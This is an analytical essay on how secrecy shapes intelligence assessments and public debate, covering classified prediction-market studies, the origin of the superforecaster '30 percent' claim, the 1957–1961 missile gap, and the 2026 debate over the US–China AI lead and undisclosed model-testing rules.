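The American research measured what readers understood, using a prediction market that the intelligence community ran on its classified network from 2010 to 2020. Participants bought and sold shares in future events with points instead of money. For example, a share might pay 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 60 points would then imply about a 60 percent chance of a test. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the market, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

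Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, drew 99 questions from 41 classified reports from 2012 to 2014, each agreed by analysts from several agencies. In their fictional example, a report contains a warning, made with moderate confidence, that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence. The matching question in the prediction market is whether two armed groups will clash before a certain date, with at least 100 dead within a week. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the percentage probability that each report implied for its questions, though most questions got estimates from only two or three of them.

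The market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.416 for the probabilities readers inferred from the reports. Forecasting 50 percent every time would give an error of 0.5, not much worse than the reports.

Fresher news doesn't explain the market's lead. Traders did have fresher news, because the market's questions opened at least 13 days after the reports came out. If that explained the lead, it would have grown with the delay, but it was largest when the delay was short and nearly disappeared when the delay passed 50 days. The strict wording of questions like the one about 100 deaths doesn't explain the lead either, because the lead was 0.127 on 28 questions that kept the reports' own loose language.

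Neither the market nor the reports compare well with the crude rule of answering "no" to every question. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so that rule would have had an average error of about 0.18, though nobody could have known that share in advance and the rule would have missed all 18 events. Still, both methods gave dramatic events probabilities that were far too high. Of the 24 events to which the readers' versions of the reports gave roughly 60 to 80 percent, 8 happened. Of the 15 events the market put in that range, 4 happened. The Canadian analysts had the opposite problem of being too cautious. Stastny and Lehner had no clear explanation, though they thought their questions were unusually hard. Choosing questions from passages about possible crises may also have produced many events that were never going to happen.

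Stastny and Lehner also asked the readers for their own forecasts, before and after reading. On average, reading the reports did not reliably make these forecasts more accurate. Of those that changed in accuracy, 113 improved and 91 got worse, a difference that could easily be chance. In 37 cases a reader's forecast moved away from the report's, and 32 of those moves were improvements. Perhaps the reports were better at explaining a situation than at predicting it, but 37 cases are too few to be sure.

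Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the accuracy scores might have reflected the readers' own forecasts rather than the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts just before interpreting each report, and the two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.52. Reports also scored better when the readers interpreting them were good forecasters. Mandel recalculated the results as Brier scores.

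| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| What readers thought the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same event ought to be correlated. For example, a person's guesses at next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto will resemble the figures on a weather site, because summer is warmer than winter in both. The fair test is whether a reader's interpretation resembles that reader's own view more than it resembles other readers' views. The correlation was 0.43 with the reader's own view and 0.26 with others' views, from which Lehner and Stastny estimated that personal bias explained about 12 percent of the variation in the interpretations.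 They added that a report is only as accurate as its readers' interpretations of it.

The reply is convincing about the size of the bias but less so about why the market won. Five people working alone did about as well as a market with thousands of participants, which counts against crediting the win to the wisdom of the crowd. Mandel's last row is weak evidence that reading the reports helped, because the readers had also thought about recent events before giving those final forecasts, and the spread printed beside the 0.150 is so large that it may be a misprint.

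These results show that a classified, coordinated report can leave a well-informed reader with a poor forecast. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations of the same report were at least 50 percentage points apart. The results don't show how much secret information helps, because the report writers, the readers and the people on the market all had clearances.

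The prediction market, whose funding ran out in 2020, had almost no influence on American intelligence assessments. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials and analysts, one of whom guessed that finished assessments had cited it 10 to 20 times in total. Most interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics for this, and more than half blamed a lack of interest in probabilities. Analysts who have built a career on knowing a country gain little by citing forecasts that may contradict their own.

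### Where the 30 percent claim comes from

A much more famous study did compare outsiders with people who had clearances. People usually cite it as showing that superforecasters, the most accurate participants in the Good Judgment Project, beat intelligence analysts with classified access by 30 percent.

The columnist David Ignatius published a version of it in The Washington Post on November 1, 2013. Citing a participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data".

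People now cite a later study for the claim, an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a program manager at the intelligence community's research agency, and three colleagues. The paper compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project and sells its forecasts. They also point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, so he must have had other figures or very incomplete ones.

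The winning side was a computer's combination of forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters, not a team of superforecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) shows how much the result depended on how the forecasts were combined. It is a review of the evidence by the research consultancy Arb, posted on a forum under its members' usernames.

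| How the project combined outsiders' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the classified market |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Best algorithm | 34.7 percent better |

The algorithm combined people's latest forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters with good records, and moved the result closer to 0 or 100 percent. This last adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several of them each say 70 percent, their combined evidence justifies a higher figure. One common formula replaces a probability p with p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70 percent into 84 percent.

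The analysts' forecasts were combined only through a market, which apparently had little trading, and that makes prices less reliable. Arb suspects that the same algorithm would have closed much of the gap if someone had applied it to forecasts from analysts, which is plausible but untested. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that choosing elite forecasters made a much bigger difference than choosing between a market and a poll, so the quality of the people may matter more than Arb's explanation allows. Goldstein's comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the people, because the algorithm favours people with good records and so partly selects who counts.

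Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning method from about 20 candidates after seeing the results. This problem is less serious here than it would normally be, because several other candidates performed within 2 percent of the winner.

The claim changed as people repeated it. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an early version, that the project had beaten a classified market by 25 or 30 percent, which is close to what Goldstein later reported. Later versions replaced the project with "superforecasters" and the market with "analysts". Even Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that superforecasters had outperformed American intelligence analysts by roughly 30 percent, citing Goldstein. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler have since corrected their company's website and say there is no direct comparison of superforecasters with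 the classified market.

The middle row of the table is the most useful for judging the value of secret information, because it compares one market with another. Outsiders without clearances did about as well as insiders with them. Secret information may have added little on these questions, or it may have helped while something else cancelled the advantage. For example, a commenter on Arb's post noted that insiders could have been betting outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa betting on the price of the rouble. There is also no public record of how often participants looked up secret reporting before they traded.

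### What carries over to foreign AI programs

According to the rules Stastny and Lehner quote, the classified market's questions could be settled by news sources such as the BBC, Reuters and The Economist, or by two or more independent reports, apparently including classified ones. So the market could in principle have included questions about how many AI chips Huawei had made or whether a Chinese lab was hiding a better model. But someone would have had to find a reliable answer by the closing date, usually within a year, and Stastny and Lehner give no separate results for such questions. Both answers would be secrets in Nye's sense, where a spy can help most. The evidence therefore gives an outsider good reason to compete with the agencies at forecasting elections, wars and treaties, but not at judging what a closed data centre contains.

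It also provides little evidence about technology. Newer work is still mostly about geopolitics. In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi studied a real-money market that ran in 2023 and 2024. Expertise may help much more in forecasting whether a training method will work at ten times the scale than in forecasting an election. Arb's reviewers thought so, but with only 40 percent confidence.

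Many judgments about AI are of kinds that Mandel and Barnes set aside, such as conditional forecasts and explanations. A judgment about whether Beijing would accept limits on training if Washington offered them first is a conditional forecast, which nobody can score if Washington never makes the offer. The September 2026 claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development is an explanation. The Canadian method would not detect that an agency was terrible at explanations, which could be true even if it had an excellent record of forecasting next month's elections.

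A good average score can also hide the most important error. Suppose an analyst gives a 2 percent chance to each of 100 possible AI breakthroughs, and one of them happens. Her Brier score is about 0.01, far better than the Canadian division's, even though she gave only a 2 percent chance to the event her government most needed to hear about. Tetlock and Mellers made the same point with the example of an analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict World War III.

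Judgments about foreign AI are also too few to score properly. A perfectly calibrated office that makes ten forecasts at 80 percent still has about a 12 percent chance of getting six or fewer right. An overconfident office whose 80 percent forecasts come true only 60 percent of the time has about a 17 percent chance of getting eight or more right. The Canadians needed hundreds of reports over nearly seven years to assess one division's forecasts.

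AI systems now make forecasts too, and they can answer far more questions than any office of analysts. Testing them on old questions is unreliable because the answers may be in their training data, so a fair test uses events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a test, called ForecastBench, and reported in October 2025 that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models but that the gap was closing. Models have improved a lot since then and may now be ahead. But even a model that beats every superforecaster on public events lacks unpublished information about a hidden program, just as human outsiders do.

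## How the gap between public and classified assessments distorts debate on AI competition

Most outsiders know assessments of foreign programs only through published summaries, leaks or politicians' paraphrases, and someone has chosen what each one includes. The missile gap is the best-known American example of the trouble this causes. Between 1957 and 1961, much of Washington believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States, but in mid-1961 the Soviets had four launchers for them.

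### The missile gap of 1957–1961

American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers at a Moscow air show in July 1955. Air Force analysts mistakenly assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, and by 1956 the intelligence community was forecasting 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs and found some ending in 20 to 24 and in 30 to 34, but none in 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making bombers in batches of five, while the forecast required batches of ten.

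Before the agencies had settled that argument, the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Air Force analysts then replaced bombers with missiles in their estimates but kept the number at 500, according to a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan, excerpted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. In December the agencies moved that date up to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States planned to have 65 ICBMs by 1961.

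Later estimates were lower, and the agencies disagreed about them.

| Date of the estimate | Main figure for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | Between the other two | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| Actual launchers | 4 | | |

The main range in the February 1960 US estimate of Soviet ICBMs was 35 to 50 times too high. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer on ICBMs but did poorly on medium-range missiles.

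The best evidence against the high figures was the small number of tests. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs. A panel of outside experts advising the CIA expected the total to reach 30 to 40 by July 1959, but when it met that August it counted 25. The panel concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace. But an analyst can't easily tell a slow program from one whose tests the radars have missed.

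Some Air Force officers worried that a lower estimate would endanger their own missile program. Word spread that the CIA was hiding Soviet tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas ICBM, passed this on to Senator Stuart Symington, who wanted to be president. In August 1958 Symington took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA. A committee from several agencies investigated the claim and found nothing to support it. Lanphier's sources had probably counted shorter-range missiles as ICBMs. Lanphier then pointed out that Convair needed at least 20 tests before it could call a missile reliable, so if the Soviets had run only six, the official estimate had to be wrong. He was right, and Dulles's staff came to agree over the next few months.

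When the figures fell, the government had trouble explaining why. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress in January 1960 that the new estimate reflected what the Soviets would probably do, while earlier ones had reflected what they could do. This was an improvement, because people had been comparing the most missiles the Soviets could build with the number America planned, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out. But to a suspicious senator, the administration seemed to have changed the definition to get a smaller number. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing a week later, said he wanted to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

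John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, saying on television in October that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* cites a letter in which Dulles, the head of the CIA, described briefing Kennedy on Soviet missiles on July 23, 1960. The letter disproves the common story that Kennedy didn't know better because nobody had shown him the intelligence. When Kennedy asked how America itself stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department, so he could tell Kennedy about Soviet missiles but not how the two countries compared.

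Satellite photographs settled the matter slowly. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined, though at lower resolution. But analysts could not rule out a large missile force until they had pictures of every place where one could be. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. By September the agencies had enough pictures to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

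### Why officials could not correct the number

President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the missing bombers. He also knew about the U-2 flights and a radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests. When Senator Symington complained to him in August 1958, Eisenhower said Symington's sources couldn't know everything that people higher up knew. He could not explain further, because Congress didn't know the U-2 existed. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he said the missile gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction. But he gave no evidence, and the president-elect had just won the election partly by saying the opposite.

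The Soviets had been tracking the U-2 and protesting privately, so the secrecy kept Americans ignorant of something Moscow already knew. Moscow may also have known what the estimates contained. At the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados said that William Whalen, a Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, had access to them. If Prados is right, Khrushchev could have learned what most American senators could not, which was how well his bluff was working.

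Publishing the classified estimates in early 1960 would have reinforced the scare over a missile gap. The agencies' main figure of 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 was at least twice the American plan, so an accurate summary would have seemed to confirm the gap. Even the Army and Navy, whose estimates were the lowest, predicted more than ten times as many missiles as the Soviets turned out to have, and other officials discounted those estimates partly because the two services competed with the Air Force for money. Secrecy prolonged the analysts' mistake but did not cause it.

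Howard Stoertz, who wrote the internal review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), concluded that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. He blamed the Soviet successes of 1957 and the fact that people outside the agencies had publicly compared estimates of Soviet forces with American plans, which the agencies themselves had not done. An agency reviewing its own work has a reason to reach that conclusion, but Stoertz freely called the estimates gross exaggerations, and it was politicians and journalists who made the comparison.

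Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and the White House backed away from his remark. The reduced estimate of Soviet missiles came out that September, and four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had spent years warning about the gap, leaked its main finding. On October 21 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, officially confirmed the American advantage in a speech.

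### Belfield's warning about AI races

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, uses the missile gap and the German atomic bomb as warnings to people who work on AI. He argues that in both cases, brilliant and well-meaning people persuaded their government to race a rival that wasn't racing. He fears that people who worry about the dangers of AI will one day decide that China has perhaps a 10 percent chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They might then support an American crash program costing 0.4 percent of GDP a year, as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. If China were not racing, the program would mainly make those dangers arrive sooner.

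The lessons he draws are to find out whether the rival is racing, to be careful when people emphasise secrecy, and to remember that governments can't race without scientists. His example for secrecy is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project after learning in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

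Some of Belfield's missile history needs correcting. He dates the discovery that the Soviets had only four ICBMs to the estimate of June 1961, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time. But the agencies' main figure that month was still 50 to 100. Belfield also presents the largest nuclear test in history, on October 30, 1961, as an immediate response to Gilpatric's speech, but Khrushchev had announced the test on October 17, four days before Gilpatric spoke.

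The Soviets had not given up on ICBMs. According to Stoertz, they decided in 1958 to build only a few of their clumsy first model and concentrate on better ones. They had 38 launchers by mid-1962 and 91 by mid-1963. So there was a race, but the Americans were wrong about who was winning. Belfield's guess that the scare brought ICBMs forward by around five years therefore looks too high. The fact that the race was real also makes the comparison with AI more realistic, since nobody seriously doubts that Chinese companies are trying to build better models, and the useful question is how close they are.

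In the comments on the essay, Christian Ruhl objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. The scientists of 1939 couldn't know what Hitler would decide, and the consequences of being second might have been enormous. Belfield agreed that they were arguably right to start. He was more troubled that they kept going once they knew better, and that the missile program didn't slow down after 1961 either. His reply weakens his first lesson, because good information about a rival is much less useful if nobody changes course in response.

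Another commenter objected that two cases can't show that people usually overestimate their enemies, since Belfield mentions cases of underestimation but leaves them out of his lessons. American intelligence had missed nearly every important Soviet missile breakthrough, including Sputnik, according to the National Security Archive (2020). An analyst who dismissed the Soviet program in late 1957 would have been repeating that mistake. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale, not an average. That is fair, but it means readers can't use his essay to estimate how likely a given AI scare is to be false.

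Ruhl and Belfield later argued in a joint article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that better assessment could have delayed the missile build-up. No American had ever seen a Soviet ICBM, but anyone can download and examine GLM-5.2. For AI, Belfield's warning therefore applies best to what outsiders can't examine, such as unreleased models and the Chinese government's plans.

### How the public version goes wrong

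Secrecy distorted the missile debate in several ways that have different remedies. The most obvious is selective disclosure, in which officials release some findings and hold back others. It can mislead even people with clearances. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, where Ellsberg and other strategists were studying how to survive a Soviet attack. According to Kaplan, RAND then received estimates only from the Air Force, whose figures were the highest in the annual estimates. RAND's analysts, unaware that other agencies expected about 50 Soviet missiles, thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against 150 instead of 500.

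An official's anonymity doesn't necessarily make readers more sceptical of a selective disclosure, and may even reassure them. *Unnamed but Reassuring*, a 2024 paper based on two survey experiments, argues that unattributed official disclosures can raise support for using force because people infer that the policy will succeed.

Another problem is that caveats and dissent get lost. In February 1961 Sherman Kent dictated a note for briefings to Congress. He explained that the agencies knew a good deal about how the Soviet missile performed, but that their evidence on how many the Soviets had was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that they would have preferred not to give numbers. That caveat would have helped Congress judge the missile gap, but the note remained an unpublished draft, which Stoertz's office found in 1968.

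The government published a version of its 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons but removed much of the doubt. The classified text introduced its main conclusions with "we judge" and named the agencies that disagreed. The public paper presented several of those conclusions as facts. It mentioned only that "some" specialists believed the aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons. Readers couldn't tell that these specialists included the Energy Department's centrifuge experts, who knew the most about the subject.

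Delay does less damage when a subject changes slowly. The CIA approved its history of the missile gap for release in 2011, half a century late, and historians could still use it. AI rankings go out of date within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September on a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). If officials took six months to clear an assessment of K3 for release, the assessment would be accurate, but few people would still consider the model important.

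Overclassification means keeping something secret when its release would do little or no harm. Aftergood (2013), in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*, accepts that secrecy clearly helps when it protects a source's identity, a current military operation or the design of an advanced weapon, but considers many other cases doubtful. He spent years on one such case, the government's decades-long refusal to publish even its total intelligence spending. After Aftergood sued, the CIA released the 1997 figure, $26.6 billion, but it soon began refusing again and later fought in court to withhold budgets from as far back as 1947. Congress then required annual publication, and the government has released the total every year since 2007 without any obvious harm.

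Overclassification can also make the assessments themselves worse. Agencies strongly prefer classified information to open sources, sometimes at the expense of accuracy, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2021). An analyst with this preference might rely more on an intercepted boast about a Chinese model than on the model's published weights.

Political pressure affects an assessment before anyone decides what to publish. In March 2025 President Trump invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, saying it was acting with Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council judged that the government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed. Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director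 of National Intelligence, had asked in an email for changes so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The council's analysts kept their main conclusion.

In May the government released the memo in response to a freedom of information request. About a week later Gabbard removed Michael Collins, the Council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever her reasons, analysts could see that the two people responsible for an unwelcome judgment had lost their jobs soon after it became public.

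There is no public evidence that anyone has since changed a judgment on AI for this reason. It is also hard to guess which way an analyst would slant a judgment, because a president who boasts of a large lead might not welcome news that China is close, while officials who want money for American AI might.

Finally, officials sometimes point to evidence that the public can't see. In August 1964 Congress authorised military action in Vietnam after the government reported two North Vietnamese attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. When senators questioned the second attack in 1968, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cited a "highly classified and unimpeachable source", meaning intercepted messages. In a study the NSA released in 2005, Robert Hanyok, a historian at the agency, concluded from the intercepts that the second attack never happened and that the agency had left most of the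 relevant messages out of its reports. McNamara's source was real, but few of his listeners could check whether it supported what he said. Public readers of the House report of November 2026 likewise can't check whether its classified annex supports what the report says.

### Whether people trust information more because it is secret

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested whether people think better of information when it is labeled "secret". In their first experiment, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

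The other experiments used real government documents. In one, people read two papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, which took opposite sides on whether America should stop a sale of fighter jets between two foreign countries. The researchers told each participant that one paper had been classified and the other had always been public, but they assigned these labels at random. Most people thought the supposedly classified paper was more accurate and better reasoned. Because the labels were random, differences in the papers' quality can't explain the result.

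In the last experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. People who believed it had been secret rated it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the council's decisions based on it were wiser.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the findings slightly disturbing in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013), but several of his readers thought the participants had been sensible. One argued that officials write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read the result. Another pointed out that someone writing a secret document can use every public source and some secret ones, so the document should be better on average.

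These are good reasons to expect more from a secret document before reading it. They are weaker afterward, because the text is much better evidence of its quality than the stamp on it. But a reader who knows nothing about fighter jets may have little besides the stamp to judge it by. The experiments show that the label changes people's opinions, but the researchers didn't compare the ratings with an independent measure of each document's quality, so the results don't show that the label makes those opinions less accurate.

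One of Schneier's readers, who had read the full paper, said the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics on which people had no opinions. The effect may be smaller for Chinese AI because many people have already made up their minds about it. It may be largest for narrow technical claims, such as how many chips a particular factory makes.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Officials with clearances may be even more impressed by secrets than the public is. In his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*, Ellsberg recalled a conversation with Henry Kissinger in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg warned him about what would happen when he gained access to the most closely held material.

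Ellsberg said Kissinger would be exhilarated at first, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without knowing the secret material. After a couple of weeks he would get used to having it and start to think everybody without access was a fool. Over two or three years he would discover that the secret material was often wrong too, but by then he would have stopped learning from people who lacked it. Whenever an expert without a clearance spoke, Kissinger would be wondering what the expert would say if he knew what Kissinger knew, and concentrating on hiding that knowledge from him. Ellsberg warned him that he could become "something like a moron", unable to learn from most people in the world, however much they knew about their own subjects.

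This is one man's account, published more than 30 years later, but he was describing something that had happened to him at RAND. "My clearances had been my undoing", he wrote in a passage that Belfield quotes, because secret estimates had convinced him of a missile gap that did not exist. He and his colleagues believed they knew more about the danger than Congress, the generals or even the president. In fact, Eisenhower knew more than they did, and the Army's analysts had a more accurate estimate.

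Ellsberg's warning that officials with clearances stop listening to people without them applies unusually well to AI, because much of the expertise is outside government. An official who reads an intercepted message about a Chinese training run may need an engineer to explain that the plan couldn't work. If the official can't show the message to the engineer, and no longer listens to engineers who haven't seen it, the official is worse informed for having read it. The remedy is to give some outside experts clearances, though Ellsberg would presumably have warned that clearances would change them in the same way.

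### How far ahead the United States is in 2026

President Trump said in 2026 that "we're beating China by a lot" on AI. In late June, an article in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted him and also reported that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". Many readers would conclude that secret assessments contradict the president.

Trump's claim and Axios's might not conflict, because Trump was describing the size of the lead and Axios was describing how quickly it was shrinking. The claim that the agencies were surprised also has no named source. To judge it, a reader would need to know which agency made the mistaken forecast, when it was made, which abilities it covered, and how far off it was, since an error of a month would matter much less than an error of a year.

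The Japanese part of the claim is also odd. The product Axios describes, Fugu Ultra from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, switches between publicly available models, including American ones. Combining other developers' models doesn't show that Sakana could train one as good, so Fugu Ultra would not have proved the agencies wrong if they had expected Japan to be far behind in training models.

The public evidence on China is much better, and it puts some limits on what Trump can have meant. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in July, level with GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis placed the same model beside the newer GPT-5.5, which would make the lead smaller. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins, told the Associated Press in September that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Six months may be "a lot" of time for selling software, but it is very little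 for negotiating a treaty.

Public comparisons cover only released models, so secret information could still change the results. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese might well have excellent models in private, but he gave no evidence. American companies hold back stronger models, so an assessment that added any unreleased Chinese models but left out the American ones would be as lopsided as the missile gap estimates.

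The politics resemble those of 1960, when Eisenhower said there was no missile gap and his critics called him complacent. An incumbent's optimism is weak evidence in either direction, though some people will see Trump's confidence as evidence that he is hiding bad news. Eisenhower had the same incentive to sound confident, and he was right about the gap.

### What the threat assessment and the testing framework leave out

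The public threat assessment of March 2026 doesn't settle the size of the lead, and its critics complain about other gaps. According to Defense One, neither the document nor the officials presenting it to the Senate meaningfully discussed AI in disinformation or election interference, although both had been prominent in 2024. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) praises much of the analysis but criticizes the assessment for hedging on current cyber operations and on the form a crisis over Taiwan would most likely take.

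These omissions probably have different causes. Agencies ordinarily have reason to say little about current cyber operations, because describing them shows the hackers what the agencies can see. That reason hardly applies to election interference, which the same agencies had discussed in public two years earlier. A change of priorities is a more likely explanation. The administration had closed government programs against disinformation, and *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) quotes the foreword's warning against treating every problem in the world as a direct threat. Readers can't tell whether the analysts stopped studying election interference or only stopped publishing on it, so it would be wrong to cite the silence as evidence that the danger has passed.

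At the Senate hearing, Gabbard described an extortion campaign from August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and religious institutions. Defense One calls the operation "China-run". That same August, Anthropic published an account of what looks like the same campaign and blamed a cybercriminal without naming a country. Perhaps the agencies had secret evidence of a Chinese link, or perhaps someone confused the campaign with a Chinese spying operation that Anthropic reported later in the year. An outsider who repeats "China-run" is assuming the secret evidence exists.

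In early November the administration was also refusing to release information about its framework for testing American models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An executive order of June 2026 had called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The administration has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but without revealing them it could publish who runs the tests, what subjects they cover and what happens when a model fails. It already does something similar for intelligence, where ICD 203 is public but most of the assessments written under it are secret.

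Without those facts, nobody outside government can tell whether officials hold American and Chinese models to the same standard. If an official announced that a Chinese model was too dangerous to use, a researcher would want to know whether American models had passed the test that the Chinese model failed.

### A secret that bred a false suspicion

Secrecy can also make people believe in a danger that isn't there. An American encryption standard adopted in 2000 included a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now protect much of the internet's traffic. The NSA had produced the curves from long numbers called seeds. Anyone could use the published formula to check that a seed produced the right curve, but the agency never explained where the seeds came from.

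This left room for the theory that the NSA had deliberately chosen a weak curve. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have tried about a million seeds, found one that gave a weak curve, and published that seed as though it were random. The published check would still have worked. The theory became more credible in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a backdoor in a different standard.

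People spent years looking for the origin of the seeds, trying many phrases because an NSA employee had recalled that they came from a joke phrase. On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the solution three years earlier, reproduced the result.

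A backdoor is now much less plausible, though someone could in theory have tried many clock times until one gave a weak curve. The agency could probably have prevented most of the suspicion with a paragraph of explanation in 2000. It may not have been guarding a secret, since the employee's story suggests that the people involved had forgotten. Outsiders had some reason to suspect a plot, and they couldn't tell whether the agency was hiding one or had forgotten.

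The undisclosed testing framework could cause the same problem. If the government delays one company's model and lets a rival's through, people will wonder whether the first model failed a test or its maker was out of favor with someone in the White House, and even an honest official couldn't reassure them.

### When to defer to officials with clearances

The missile gap also shows the benefits of secrecy. Penkovskiy, who gave the West about 5,000 pages of Soviet documents, was still spying for the CIA and the British when the estimate fell in September 1961. The Soviets arrested him the following year and executed him in 1963. A public explanation of the new figure might have exposed him sooner. Disclosure can also provoke a rival. Belfield suggests, following Ellsberg, that Gilpatric's speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This is speculation,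 but a government that learned that China was weaker than it pretended would have to consider how Beijing might react if that became public.

Outsiders also cannot reasonably expect to see the proof before they believe anything. If several agencies warn that hackers are using a particular flaw, a company should fix it without waiting to see the intercepts. The fix costs little, the agencies have access that the company lacks, and they will look foolish within weeks if they are wrong. A crash program to beat China to a powerful AI is expensive and hard to reverse, so the same kind of unseen evidence should count for less in deciding whether to start one.

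How much to believe an official's claim also depends on how likely the official would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a Chinese lab has a hidden model far better than its public one, and an official then says that classified evidence shows it does. The figures below are invented.

| Who makes the claim | Chance of making it if true | Chance of making it if false | Researcher's new estimate |
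|---|---|---|---|
| An official seeking money for an American program | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| An official with nothing to gain | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| An official whose own policy the claim embarrasses | 30% | 2% | 79% |

The third official is the least likely to speak up but the most convincing when they do, because how convincing an official is depends on the ratio between the two chances. That ratio is 2 to 1 for the first official and 15 to 1 for the third.

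Deference to officials is most reasonable on facts that a spy or a sensor could have picked up, such as whether a data centre is running, when several agencies have reviewed the answer and said how confident they are. It also helps if the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong. Officials deserve much less deference on whether a training method will work, because people in the labs know more about that, or on how far China is behind unreleased American models, because intelligence agencies don't normally study those models. They deserve no special deference on whether a race is worth running, since that depends on what people value as well as what the agencies know.

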